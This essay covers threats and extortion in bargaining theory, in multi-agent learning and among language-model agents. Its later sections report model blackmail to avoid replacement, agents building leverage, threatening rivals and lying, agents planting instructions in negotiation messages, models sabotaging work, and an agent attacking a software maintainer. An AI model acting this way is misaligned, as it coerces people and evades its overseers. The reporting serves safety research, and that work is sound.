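Suppose Bob the baker has spent $1 on ingredients for a loaf and says he will throw it away unless Alice pays for it. If giving her the loaf is slightly more trouble than binning it, he would bin it anyway, so he is only warning her. If binning it is slightly more trouble, he is making a threat. Whether he is threatening her therefore depends on a trivial difference in effort. A rule that paid Bob only for the trouble of handing over the bread might give him a cent, so he would lose 99 cents on every loaf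 and soon stop baking.

Bob could solve this by phoning Alice before he bakes. He has not yet spent the $1 on ingredients and would prefer not to bake without her money, so Alice has to cover that cost, and they might agree on $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she could promise $1.01 either way, or $2.02 if she wants it and nothing otherwise. Both arrangements pay Bob $1.01 on average. But many customers walk in without a prior agreement. The example shows that a baseline must specify a time, because the same refusal looks different before and after one party has spent money it can't recover.

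Schelling's examples of threats include a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Once the employer has refused, the strikers may lose more in wages than they could ever gain from the raise. If they have better jobs waiting elsewhere, their plan to leave is a warning rather than a threat, because they would gain by leaving. A strike looks harmless when compared with the workers' absence, because an employer with no workers would have no output either.

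The third case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A crash is the worst outcome for both. In Schelling's terms, a driver who will go straight whatever happens has made a commitment rather than a threat, because a threat is conditional on what the other side does. Like someone making a threat, he aims to leave the other driver with the last chance to prevent the crash. Diffractor imagines a driver whose car never had a steering wheel. Any sensible opponent would swerve, and the driver would do well without having done anything to bring this about. He would look to the other driver just like someone who had torn out the wheel to win.

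### Punishing cheats takes the same abilities as extortion

Suppose Ben has taken $40 more than his share from a joint account, and Ana says she will spend $5 to do him $60 of harm unless he puts it back. In a second case, Ben has taken nothing, and Ana says she will do the same unless he gives her $40. The cases differ only in who was entitled to the $40. In both, Ana has to know what would hurt Ben, convince him that she is serious, check whether he has complied, and be willing to spend the $5.

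An agent that learns to enforce agreements therefore learns most of what it needs for extortion. Researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and help people do so, acknowledge this problem in their own aims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, describes punishment as a dual-use ability, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses. Social norms cannot function unless agents can punish violations. The course makes a similar point about commitment, understanding what others think and feel, and opponent shaping (influencing how other agents learn). An AI system with the wrong goals would be much more dangerous if it had these abilities.

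Political philosophers have long defended coercion as a basis for cooperation. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that it would be irrational to perform first under a contract without some assurance that the other party will follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes thought a state with the power to punish solves this problem. He also held that promises made out of fear can be binding, at least if they are needed to save one's life and no sovereign forbids them.

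Some researchers expect broad improvements in cooperative ability to do more good than harm, because cooperation adds to what people have, while gains in coercion tend to cancel out if all sides make them. But when Ana and Ben each spent $15 on a way to hurt the other, their threats canceled out and both were still $15 poorer.

It may be better to develop abilities that favor cooperation over coercion. A contract that binds nobody until both parties sign it may be harder to use for extortion than a device that lets one party bind itself alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation says there is no clear answer yet about which work to speed up or delay. It advises researchers to err on the side of caution and consult others who care about safety, because they often cannot undo a decision to publish.

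### Arguments for leaving threats out

The philosopher Braithwaite (1955) used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbors, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other when they play. *Review of Braithwaite, Theory of Games* stresses that he began with a moral problem, how to divide the playing time justly, and used the mathematics only as a tool.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to Braithwaite's result. Braithwaite gave Matthew, the trumpeter, 26 evenings for every 17 that went to Luke, the pianist. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers silence, so Matthew has less to lose if the talks fail. Rawls imagined that Matthew played the drums instead and did not care whether Luke was playing. By Braithwaite's method, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked.

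Rawls concluded that giving people shares according to their "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later book in which Rawls wrote that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, so that nobody could use such an advantage.

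Rawls thus denies that a theory of justice should take people's existing power into account. His objection does not apply to bargaining solutions used as predictions. To predict what Luke will settle for, we still need to know how much he hates the noise.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining, so he could not begin with a list of rights and instead limited which baselines the parties may bargain from. His proviso forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else worse off, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Gauthier judges whether a person has been made worse off by comparing their situation with what it would have been in the other's absence.

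Gauthier's reason is about whether people would keep the agreement. He tells a story in which masters free their slaves on the understanding that the slaves will go on serving them. Both sides should benefit, because the masters no longer have to pay for coercion and the slaves no longer suffer it. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier therefore denies that it is rational to comply with every agreement that improves on the status quo. Critics reply that his theory still ties what people receive too closely to their power, since those with little to offer have little to bargain with.

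Diffractor objects that rules which reward threats encourage people to invent worse ones. This objection does not require any theory of justice. Diffractor argues that threats do harm even if nobody carries them out, because the parties still have a reason to acquire the means to do so, which is wasteful and dangerous. Even someone who does not care how the $100 is divided has a reason to avoid that waste and danger.

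### Arguments for counting them

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan starts from a world without law, where people divide their effort between producing things, taking them from others and guarding what they have. Eventually nobody can gain by changing this mix, a result Buchanan calls the natural distribution. Everyone can then benefit from an agreement to disarm, which saves the effort spent on taking and guarding. People who were good at fighting start from a better position and get more. Buchanan accepts that the weak might agree to something close to slavery.

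Buchanan denies that we can choose a fairer starting point just because we would like one. People have a reason to break an agreement that leaves them worse off than they would be in a renewed conflict. Gauthier also cares about whether agreements last, so the two disagree partly about what happens after people disarm. In the $100 example, Ana gets $70 because she can do $40 of harm to Ben. Once she gives up that ability, Ben has a reason to keep paying her the extra $20 only if she can easily get it back. An AI agent that could restore a deleted tool from a backup would be closer to the situation Buchanan had in mind.

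A reader of Diffractor's posts doubted there was any real problem, and attributed our dislike of threat-based solutions to empathy and morality. In this view, empathy is already part of what people want. If Ana cares about Ben, hurting him would also hurt her, which weakens her threat. Morality reflects agreements people have already reached. Considering every possible threat feels like canceling those agreements and starting over, which nobody wants. But this does not show that the solution is wrong for people who really are starting over.

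If this reply is right, our discomfort is not evidence against the solution. The reply explains the discomfort well, but it doesn't address Diffractor's point about investment in harm. It is also less reassuring when the bargainers are AI agents, which may have no empathy for their counterparts and may not consider themselves bound by human agreements.

Another commenter was uneasy about dismissing extreme threats because nobody would want to carry them out. Agents can choose their policies in advance, and if a policy of going straight in Chicken whenever talks fail leads to better bargains, an agent may do best by adopting it. On this view, a threat can be real even if the agent would later regret carrying it out.

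The same commenter suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what would actually happen if bargaining broke down, so that the parties would be willing to use the rule. Powerful parties may reject a rule that doesn't account for their power. For example, if the rule gives Ana $50 but she could get $70 by threatening Ben outside it, she will refuse to take part.

However, Ana can get $70 only if Ben gives in. If he never pays in response to threats, leaving the rule gains her nothing, and $50 is the best she can do. The argument therefore works only if threats would succeed even without a rule that rewards them. This is hard to check, because when the parties reach an agreement, nobody finds out what the conflict would have been like. The commenter suggested assuming that talks sometimes fail, and basing the disagreement point on what happens when they do.

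## How agents trained in games learn to extort

An AI agent can learn to coerce others in two ways. First, its developers may train it with a bargaining formula that rewards threats, so that its reward rises with the harm it could do. They could prevent this by choosing a different formula. Second, even without such a formula, an agent rewarded only for its own payoff can learn to push a partner who adapts into accepting a worse deal. Researchers have observed this in several kinds of learning agent.

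### Training with the CoCo value

Q-learning is a standard way to train an agent by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward it will get if it takes a given action in a given situation and acts well afterward. After each action, it moves the estimate toward the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the new situation. With two agents, that value depends on how they will treat each other later, so the method needs an assumption about their future behavior.

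Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, used the CoCo value for this purpose. In each situation s, the method treats the two agents' Q-values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and calculates

V₁(s) = ½ max(Q₁ + Q₂) + ½ val(Q₁ − Q₂)

V₂(s) = ½ max(Q₁ + Q₂) − ½ val(Q₁ − Q₂)

Here max is the largest total over all pairs of actions, and val is the value of the zero-sum contest over the difference. If the agents' actions lead to a new situation s′, each agent i moves its estimate toward

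rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′),

where rᵢ is its immediate reward and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Sodomka and colleagues proved that the estimates converge. Chen and colleagues explain why two agents always arrive at a single answer. The sum of the agents' values follows the update for a team with one shared goal, and the difference follows the update for a zero-sum game. Each update has only one stable point. Correlated-Q, an older method that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, failed to converge in most of their games.

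The agents take the pair of actions with the largest combined payoff, and then payments are made between them. Each agent receives a payment equal to its CoCo value minus what it expects to get from the actions, so the payments add up to zero.

Sodomka and colleagues used examples to compare the resulting strategies with those of earlier Q-learning methods. Chen and colleagues extended such examples to more agents and reported the payments. In one of their grid games, three agents must get past each other to reach goals worth 100 each. Agent B starts closest to its goal, and the other two pay it to wait. Under the extension that applies the Coco-Q calculation situation by situation, B gets 185.9, including 88.3 in payments, and the others get 49.8 each.

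In another game, a weak agent starts two steps from a shared goal worth 100. The others start one step from it, but each also has a private goal worth 1,000 three steps away. The weak agent pays them to walk away from the shared goal. Once they have moved, it is in a stronger position than they are, because it can take the shared goal and end the game before they reach their private goals.

In both games, agents benefit from the power to block or spoil, but the designers gave them that power. There appears to be no published direct test of whether agents trained with Coco-Q seek out new ways to do harm.

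The formula does predict what such a test would find. Bob's hostile option raised his CoCo value from $61 to $115.50 and lowered Alice's from $30 to −$24.50. If the option costs $10 and Bob can buy it before the rule applies, he buys it and gains a net $44.50.

If the purchase is a move within the game, the rule covers that decision too. Buying would leave Alice with −$24.50 and Bob with $105.50, while not buying would leave them with $30 and $61. Not buying gives the higher total, $91. But in the contest over the difference, Bob would buy, which would put him $130 ahead. His value is therefore (91 + 130)/2 = $110.50, so Alice pays him $49.50 not to buy the option.

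An experimenter who only counted weapons would miss this extortion, because the agent collects money for staying unarmed. The waste returns when someone outside the game decides whether to arm the agent, as when a developer chooses its tools before it negotiates.

### Extortion without a bargaining rule

The second route is easiest to see in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but over many rounds each player can respond to what the other has done. One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move.

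William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player can also use the repetition to take an unequal share. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortion strategy makes the extorter's gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the partner's gain. If Ana extorts Ben with a multiple of χ, their average payoffs satisfy

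Ana's average − 1 = χ × (Ben's average − 1).

Ana's strategy consists of four probabilities, one for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. After each outcome, the expected change in her cooperation is her probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if she has just cooperated. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero whatever Ben does, because the share of rounds in which she cooperates is the same whether we start counting now or one round later.

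Ana can therefore choose her probabilities so that the change after every outcome is proportional to

(her payoff − 1) − χ × (Ben's payoff − 1).

Since the changes average zero, this expression must also average zero, which gives the extortion equation. The table shows the calculation for a multiple of 3, with 1/26 as the constant of proportionality. Any positive constant up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.

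| Previous round | Ana's payoff − 1 | Ben's payoff − 1 | Expression | Chance that Ana cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only Ana cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ben always cooperates. In the long run, the share of rounds in which Ana cooperates, c, satisfies c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. Ben averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round, and Ana averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73.

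If Ben instead cooperates at random half the time, he gets about 1.52 and Ana gets 2.56. If he never cooperates, each gets 1. Ben does best by cooperating fully, even though each gain he makes raises Ana's payoff by three times as much. Even then, they get 5.64 per round between them, less than the 6 they could have had.

*The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that a multiple of 1 gives tit-for-tat, so the same construction produces either fair reciprocity or extortion, depending on the multiple. After a round in which both players cooperated, a tit-for-tat player always cooperates, but an extorter with a multiple above 1 sometimes defects. With a multiple of 3, it does so about 15% of the time. Unprovoked defection is therefore a sign of extortion to look for when outsiders can observe an agent's behavior but not read its policy.

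### Who gives in

Ana's strategy works because Ben adapts and she doesn't. If he refuses to cooperate at all, he loses 0.91 per round compared with giving in, while she loses 2.73. If Ana is also trying to earn as much as possible, and Ben will cooperate only with a fair partner, she does better by switching to tit-for-tat, which earns her 3 per round. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies like Ben's can foster fairness and cooperation.

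Extorters also do badly against each other, because each player's gain would have to be χ times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies do not come to dominate evolving populations. One reason is that extorters meet each other more often as they become more common.

A single extorter can do much better against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer players using either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. People cooperated with both kinds of player at similar rates once they had learned how their opponent behaved. More than half of the extorters finished with a higher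 average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Perhaps people see less point in punishing a machine for being unfair. If so, an agent that identifies itself as an AI may extort its partners more easily than a person would, at least when those partners care only about their own score.

### Learning to shape a partner

Press and Dyson derived extortion with algebra, but learning agents have since discovered it through training. This research began as an attempt to make agents cooperate. A naive learner treats its partner's behavior as fixed and adjusts its own to get more reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners usually end up defecting. Opponent shaping tries to avoid this by having an agent account for how its actions will change what its partner learns.

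*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced an early method, known as LOLA. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent does not try to do well against its partner's current policy. It tries to do well against the policy the partner will have after one more step of naive learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two policies, the agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

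V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs and η is the partner's learning rate. The partner's step depends on θ₁, so the agent chooses its behavior partly for what the partner will learn from it. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

LOLA has weaknesses that later researchers tried to fix. Each agent acts as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behavior. LOLA also requires information about how the partner learns, and accounts only for the agent's immediate effect on that learning, as *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out.

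*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that trains agents over a much longer horizon. It treats the partner's whole course of learning as one large game, in which each move is an entire episode of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the M-FOS agent sees the policies both agents have just used and picks its own next policy. It does this 100 times, and training rewards it for its total payoff. The agent does not need to know the partner's learning rule.

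Against naive learners, M-FOS discovered the extortion strategy that Press and Dyson had described. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it first teaches its partner to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, then switches between extortion and outright defection once the partner cooperates consistently. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting colored coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their color. If both players grab every coin they can, each averages 0 points. M-FOS shaped naive learners here too, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it steered them toward cooperation.

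LOLA agents can also learn to extort if they look far enough ahead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the partner's learning steps a LOLA agent anticipates. Pairs of agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated. Pairs that looked 20 steps ahead got low rewards because each agent, rather than simply defecting, was trying to extort the other. When the researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

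### Extorting a partner that has stopped training

All these partners changed their policies through further training. A system that has finished training may not be safe either, because many AI systems, including language models, also adapt during an interaction without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether adapting to an opponent during a game leaves an agent open to extortion. They first trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. It learned to identify the strategy it was facing and find the best response within the game. They then froze this agent and trained new agents against it, and the new agents learned to extort it.

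In this version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Extorters trained with one algorithm earned about 0.9 per round, and those trained with another earned about 1.25. The first group took an unfair share but still earned less than they would have from mutual cooperation.

In the third step, Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extorters against each other. Two agents with fixed extortion strategies would have ended up defecting. But these agents still adapted within each game, which left each open to extortion by the other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated. Cooperation was less stable with the second algorithm, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

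### Choosing the training partners

The same learning method can produce an extorter, a cooperator or a defector, depending on the partners it trains with:

| Training partners | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners only | The agent extorts them | Lu and colleagues; Meulemans and colleagues |
| Naive learners at first, gradually replaced by agents of the same kind | Cooperation | Lu and colleagues |
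| Agents of the same kind only | Defection | Meulemans and colleagues; Weis and colleagues |
| A mix of naive learners and agents of the same kind | Cooperation with their own kind, extortion of naive learners | Meulemans and colleagues |
| A mix of fixed strategies and agents of the same kind | Cooperation between learning agents | Weis and colleagues |
| The same mix, but each agent knows who its partner is | Defection between learning agents | Weis and colleagues |

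Meulemans and colleagues explain this as a balance between two pressures. An agent whose partners learn naively moves from defection to extortion, because extorting them is more profitable than mutual defection. When its partners also extort, extortion becomes less profitable and the agent moves toward cooperation. A group of only sophisticated agents lacks the first pressure, so it keeps defecting.

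In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, fixed strategies have a similar effect through a different mechanism. An agent that plays half its games against unknown fixed strategies must learn to adapt during a game, and its other partners can then shape how it adapts. If it knows from the start whom it is facing, it does not need to learn to adapt.

Even the right mix of agents may not lead to cooperation if the learning method is poor. When Meulemans and colleagues used the M-FOS learning rule to train the same kind of neural network on a mixed group, the whole group ended up defecting. They attribute this to the rule giving too much weight to the current episode compared with later ones.

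In the fourth row of the table, the agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, although nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A developer who tested such an agent only against copies of itself would see cooperation and could wrongly conclude that it was safe to deploy with weaker partners.

Developers can also train an agent to resist exploitation. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a computer search for a learning rule that uses only an agent's own payoffs and experience. In the first stage, the agent spent 40% of its training with copies of itself and 40% with naive learners. The rest was split between partners that almost always took one action and partners that almost always took the other.

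Lee and colleagues then added six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round, they froze the rule, trained an opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and added that opponent to the pool. In a tournament against earlier shaping methods, agents using the new rule had the highest average score across five games, adjusted for differences in scale. They also scored highest against copies of themselves.

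### Rewards and punishments

Part of that success against copies may come from how Lee and colleagues assigned rewards. During training with a copy, each agent received the average of both agents' payoffs, so it had nothing to gain by taking a larger share. With all other partners, it received only its own payoff. Sharing rewards this way removes the motive for extortion, but only between agents that the same developer controls.

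Rewarding agents for outperforming their partners makes extortion harder to discourage. An extorter that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to relent when its partner stops cooperating, because it loses more than the partner does. A prize for finishing ahead weakens that reason. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports this effect in an experiment with people. A developer who ranks negotiating agents by how far they beat the other side creates a similar incentive.

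In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can punish each other only by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game called CleanUp-lite, which gives players a separate way to attack. Two agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Each prefers that the other do the cleaning. Either agent can also zap the other, freezing it for a while so it can't clean or harvest.

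Agents trained only with naive partners got those partners to clean significantly more than the agents did, and to zap less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by older methods, because there were more apples. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other even less.

So the ability to attack did not lead to more attacks. However, we can't tell from a low rate of zapping why the agents behaved peacefully. In the $100 example, Ana's threat gained her an extra $20 without any harm. Researchers could test whether the possibility of zapping affects how the agents share the cleaning by removing one agent's ability to zap and seeing whether that agent cleans more.

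### From simple games to real negotiations

Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma is milder than the threats in earlier examples. Ana can only withhold cooperation, and Ben can always guarantee himself 1 by defecting. Even when she extorts him, he gets 1.91, which is more than he would get with no cooperation. Bob's hostile option, by contrast, left Alice much worse off than if he had ignored her. The Prisoner's Dilemma results show that agents learn to exploit a partner's willingness to adapt, but not that they learn to seek more destructive ways of doing so.

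Partners of these agents also have to learn the consequences of refusing through repeated losses, over many rounds of play or training, because the agents don't announce their demands. An agent has little chance to teach this to a customer who negotiates once, although an agent that could state its policy in words might need only one message. Outside the laboratory, partners can also leave, warn others or go to court.

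Shaping also works in the Coin Game and CleanUp-lite, which have more than two actions, but both games are small. Weis and colleagues used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and small networks. They expect their path to cooperation to extend to much larger models, because those models already adapt in context and train on diverse tasks.

That path requires that each side can put pressure on the other. Two companies that keep training their agents against each other might meet this condition. A tenant bargaining with a landlord's agent probably would not, because the tenant adapts to the agent's behavior but cannot change how the agent learns. The closest match to the tenant in these experiments is the naive learner, which the trained agents extorted.

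## Threats made by language-model agents

Unlike the agents in these games, language-model agents can put their demands into words. Companies now use them to read email, run software and negotiate for users, and researchers have begun to test whether these agents make threats.

Tests of language-model agents could show that a model is willing to threaten without being told to, that its threats get it a better settlement, or that it has a habit of threatening because its training rewarded threats. Only the third finding would bear directly on bargaining rules, since the worry is that rules that reward threats would teach this habit. So far the experiments have been almost entirely about the first two.

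### Negotiations between models

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents succeed in coercing each other. In one setting, two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. An assistant earns one point if its user gets their first-choice slot, half a point if the slot is merely acceptable, and nothing if the slot is inconvenient or the talks fail. The researchers told one assistant to coerce the other and gave it tools for applying pressure. They tested six models as the coercer against three as the target, with about 100 runs for each pair.

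The coercers won their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for assistants told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting. The coercers' average score was therefore about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 an assistant would get by settling for an acceptable slot every time. Coercion raised the average score in nine of the 18 pairs and lowered it in seven.

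Most of the breakdowns occurred when the target was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tended to offer a compromise instead of giving in, and the coercer held out for more. In Nash's model, a threat shifts the split and the parties still agree. These talks went more like the case in which both sides commit to incompatible demands. A shorter message limit in the coercion runs may have added to the failures. Lying worked much better than threatening. Assistants told to deceive won their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting.

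In other settings, the target had to approve or reject a proposal under written rules. Targets that rejected the proposal usually pointed out the threat and called it irrelevant. Those that approved it never gave the threat as their reason.

The researchers told the models to coerce, so the threats are not evidence that the models would make them without being told to. Refusals are more informative because they went against those instructions. Two of the models made threats in under 1% of their runs. Over more than 2,200 runs each, across all the settings, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 17 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only four times.

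Willingness to threaten is easier to see in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), because nobody told these agents to threaten. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, bargained over road space, one for self-driving cars and the other for cars with human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both named the share they wanted, and they had a deal if the two shares added up to no more than the whole road. If they never agreed, each group got a share in proportion to its traffic. No threat could change that disagreement point, so an agent could threaten little except a higher demand.

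Threats were rare. The agents wrote a private note before each public message, and they planned a threat in only 16 of 4,958 notes. They sometimes made threats without planning to. When they planned to press the other side to move, the public message contained a threat 9.3% of the time. The same small model labeled the messages, so these counts are rough.

The agents' instructions strongly affected whether they reached a deal. Pairs told to get as much road as possible agreed in about 30% of trials, while pairs told to consider both groups' needs agreed almost every time. In one failed negotiation, the combined demands rose from 105% of the road to 142% as the messages moved from reasons to dismissal, then pressure, then a threat. Zhou and colleagues treat such patterns as associations rather than cause and effect, because failing negotiations also last longer and leave more room for threats.

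Other experiments have tested pressure that falls short of a threat. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), 17 models bargained with institutions on a person's behalf. Urgent language and claims of authority hardly changed how often the models breached the limits on what they should do or disclose. Wording had the largest effect when the institution put instructions for the model in its messages, which raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. The rate of faithful success fell by 7 points when the institution made very low offers and by 9 when it refused to change its position, so an agent that ignores a stern tone may still give way to a stubborn counterpart.

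To threaten effectively, an agent must also know what the other side cares about and use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about their partner's preferences. The models understood it early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. If this also holds for threats, a model could know what would hurt its partner but gain little from it.

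*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they made, while agents with warmer instructions made more deals but got less from each. The experiment did not measure threats as such, and dominance can be mere assertiveness, so the result is at most indirect evidence that threats succeed. It suggests that a developer who scores agents only on what they gain from completed deals will favor the more forceful ones.

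### Leverage in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has models compete against each other at running vending machines. It tells them that only the most profitable agents will keep operating after a year. It doesn't tell them to coerce their rivals, so any coercion is evidence that they are willing to do it without being told. But rewarding them for finishing ahead creates the kind of incentive that made extortion harder to discourage in the experiments with people.

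In July 2026, according to the Japanese outlet TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 set up a wholesale business without being asked and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that refused would have been no worse off than if the business had never existed, so by that baseline this was an offer rather than a threat. It also lied to suppliers about having better quotes, although Anthropic had reported five days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

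A month before, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described Claude Fable 5 planning to make a competitor dependent on its supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely stopped using such tactics, so they can return in later models.

*Andon Labs*, a summary of the tests, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the customer's supply unless the model could dictate prices. Like the island employer who prevents anyone from building boats, the model helped create the need that it then exploited. This handful of incidents shows models building up leverage before they use it, but can't establish how common the behavior is.

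### The blackmail tests

The newest Claude and GPT models almost never blackmail anyone in a test that most leading models failed in 2025. The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair.

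The researchers did not tell the models to blackmail Kyle, but they closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind, that the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was turning toward a global strategy. Another version removed this conflict and said that Alex's replacement would have the same goals. The table shows how often some of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each.

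| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed Kyle. The models used blackmail as a means to an end, as Ana does when she threatens Ben for money. Exposing the affair after the replacement would not have brought Alex back, so the message met Schelling's test for a threat.

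These results show that models can attempt blackmail under extreme pressure. The researchers counted the models' messages and did not test whether an executive would give in. The rates also do not predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to bring out misbehavior in two of its own models.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in the main version from 96% to 37%.

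A 2026 replication, *From 8B to Frontier*, covered 22 models and varied the instructions more widely. These are some of its blackmail rates:

| Model | No added instruction | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |

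Newer models were not always safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed Kyle in 95% of runs, and the rate without added instructions rose with each of the four DeepSeek versions tested. Instructions could also raise the rate. When the researchers told a small model, Ministral 8B, that all strategies were acceptable, including using personal information, its rate rose from 18% to 68%. GPT-4.1's rate was 24 percentage points lower when it was told that a compliance team would review its actions than when it was told that nobody would.

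Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed Kyle, but in every run it identified the situation as a test or an attempt to manipulate it. A reader of the study suggested that this recognition might explain the low rates. The 2025 results make this plausible, but a model that refuses on principle would also score zero, so the zeros in the table don't show which explanation is right.

At least one case of coercion has occurred outside the laboratory. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no misbehavior of this kind in real use, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Many definitions of a threat would exclude this attack because the agent did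 the harm first and left its demand implicit, but the purpose was coercive. In their own simulations, Lynch and colleagues found recent models sabotaging work and helping to conceal fraud.

### Training that reduced blackmail

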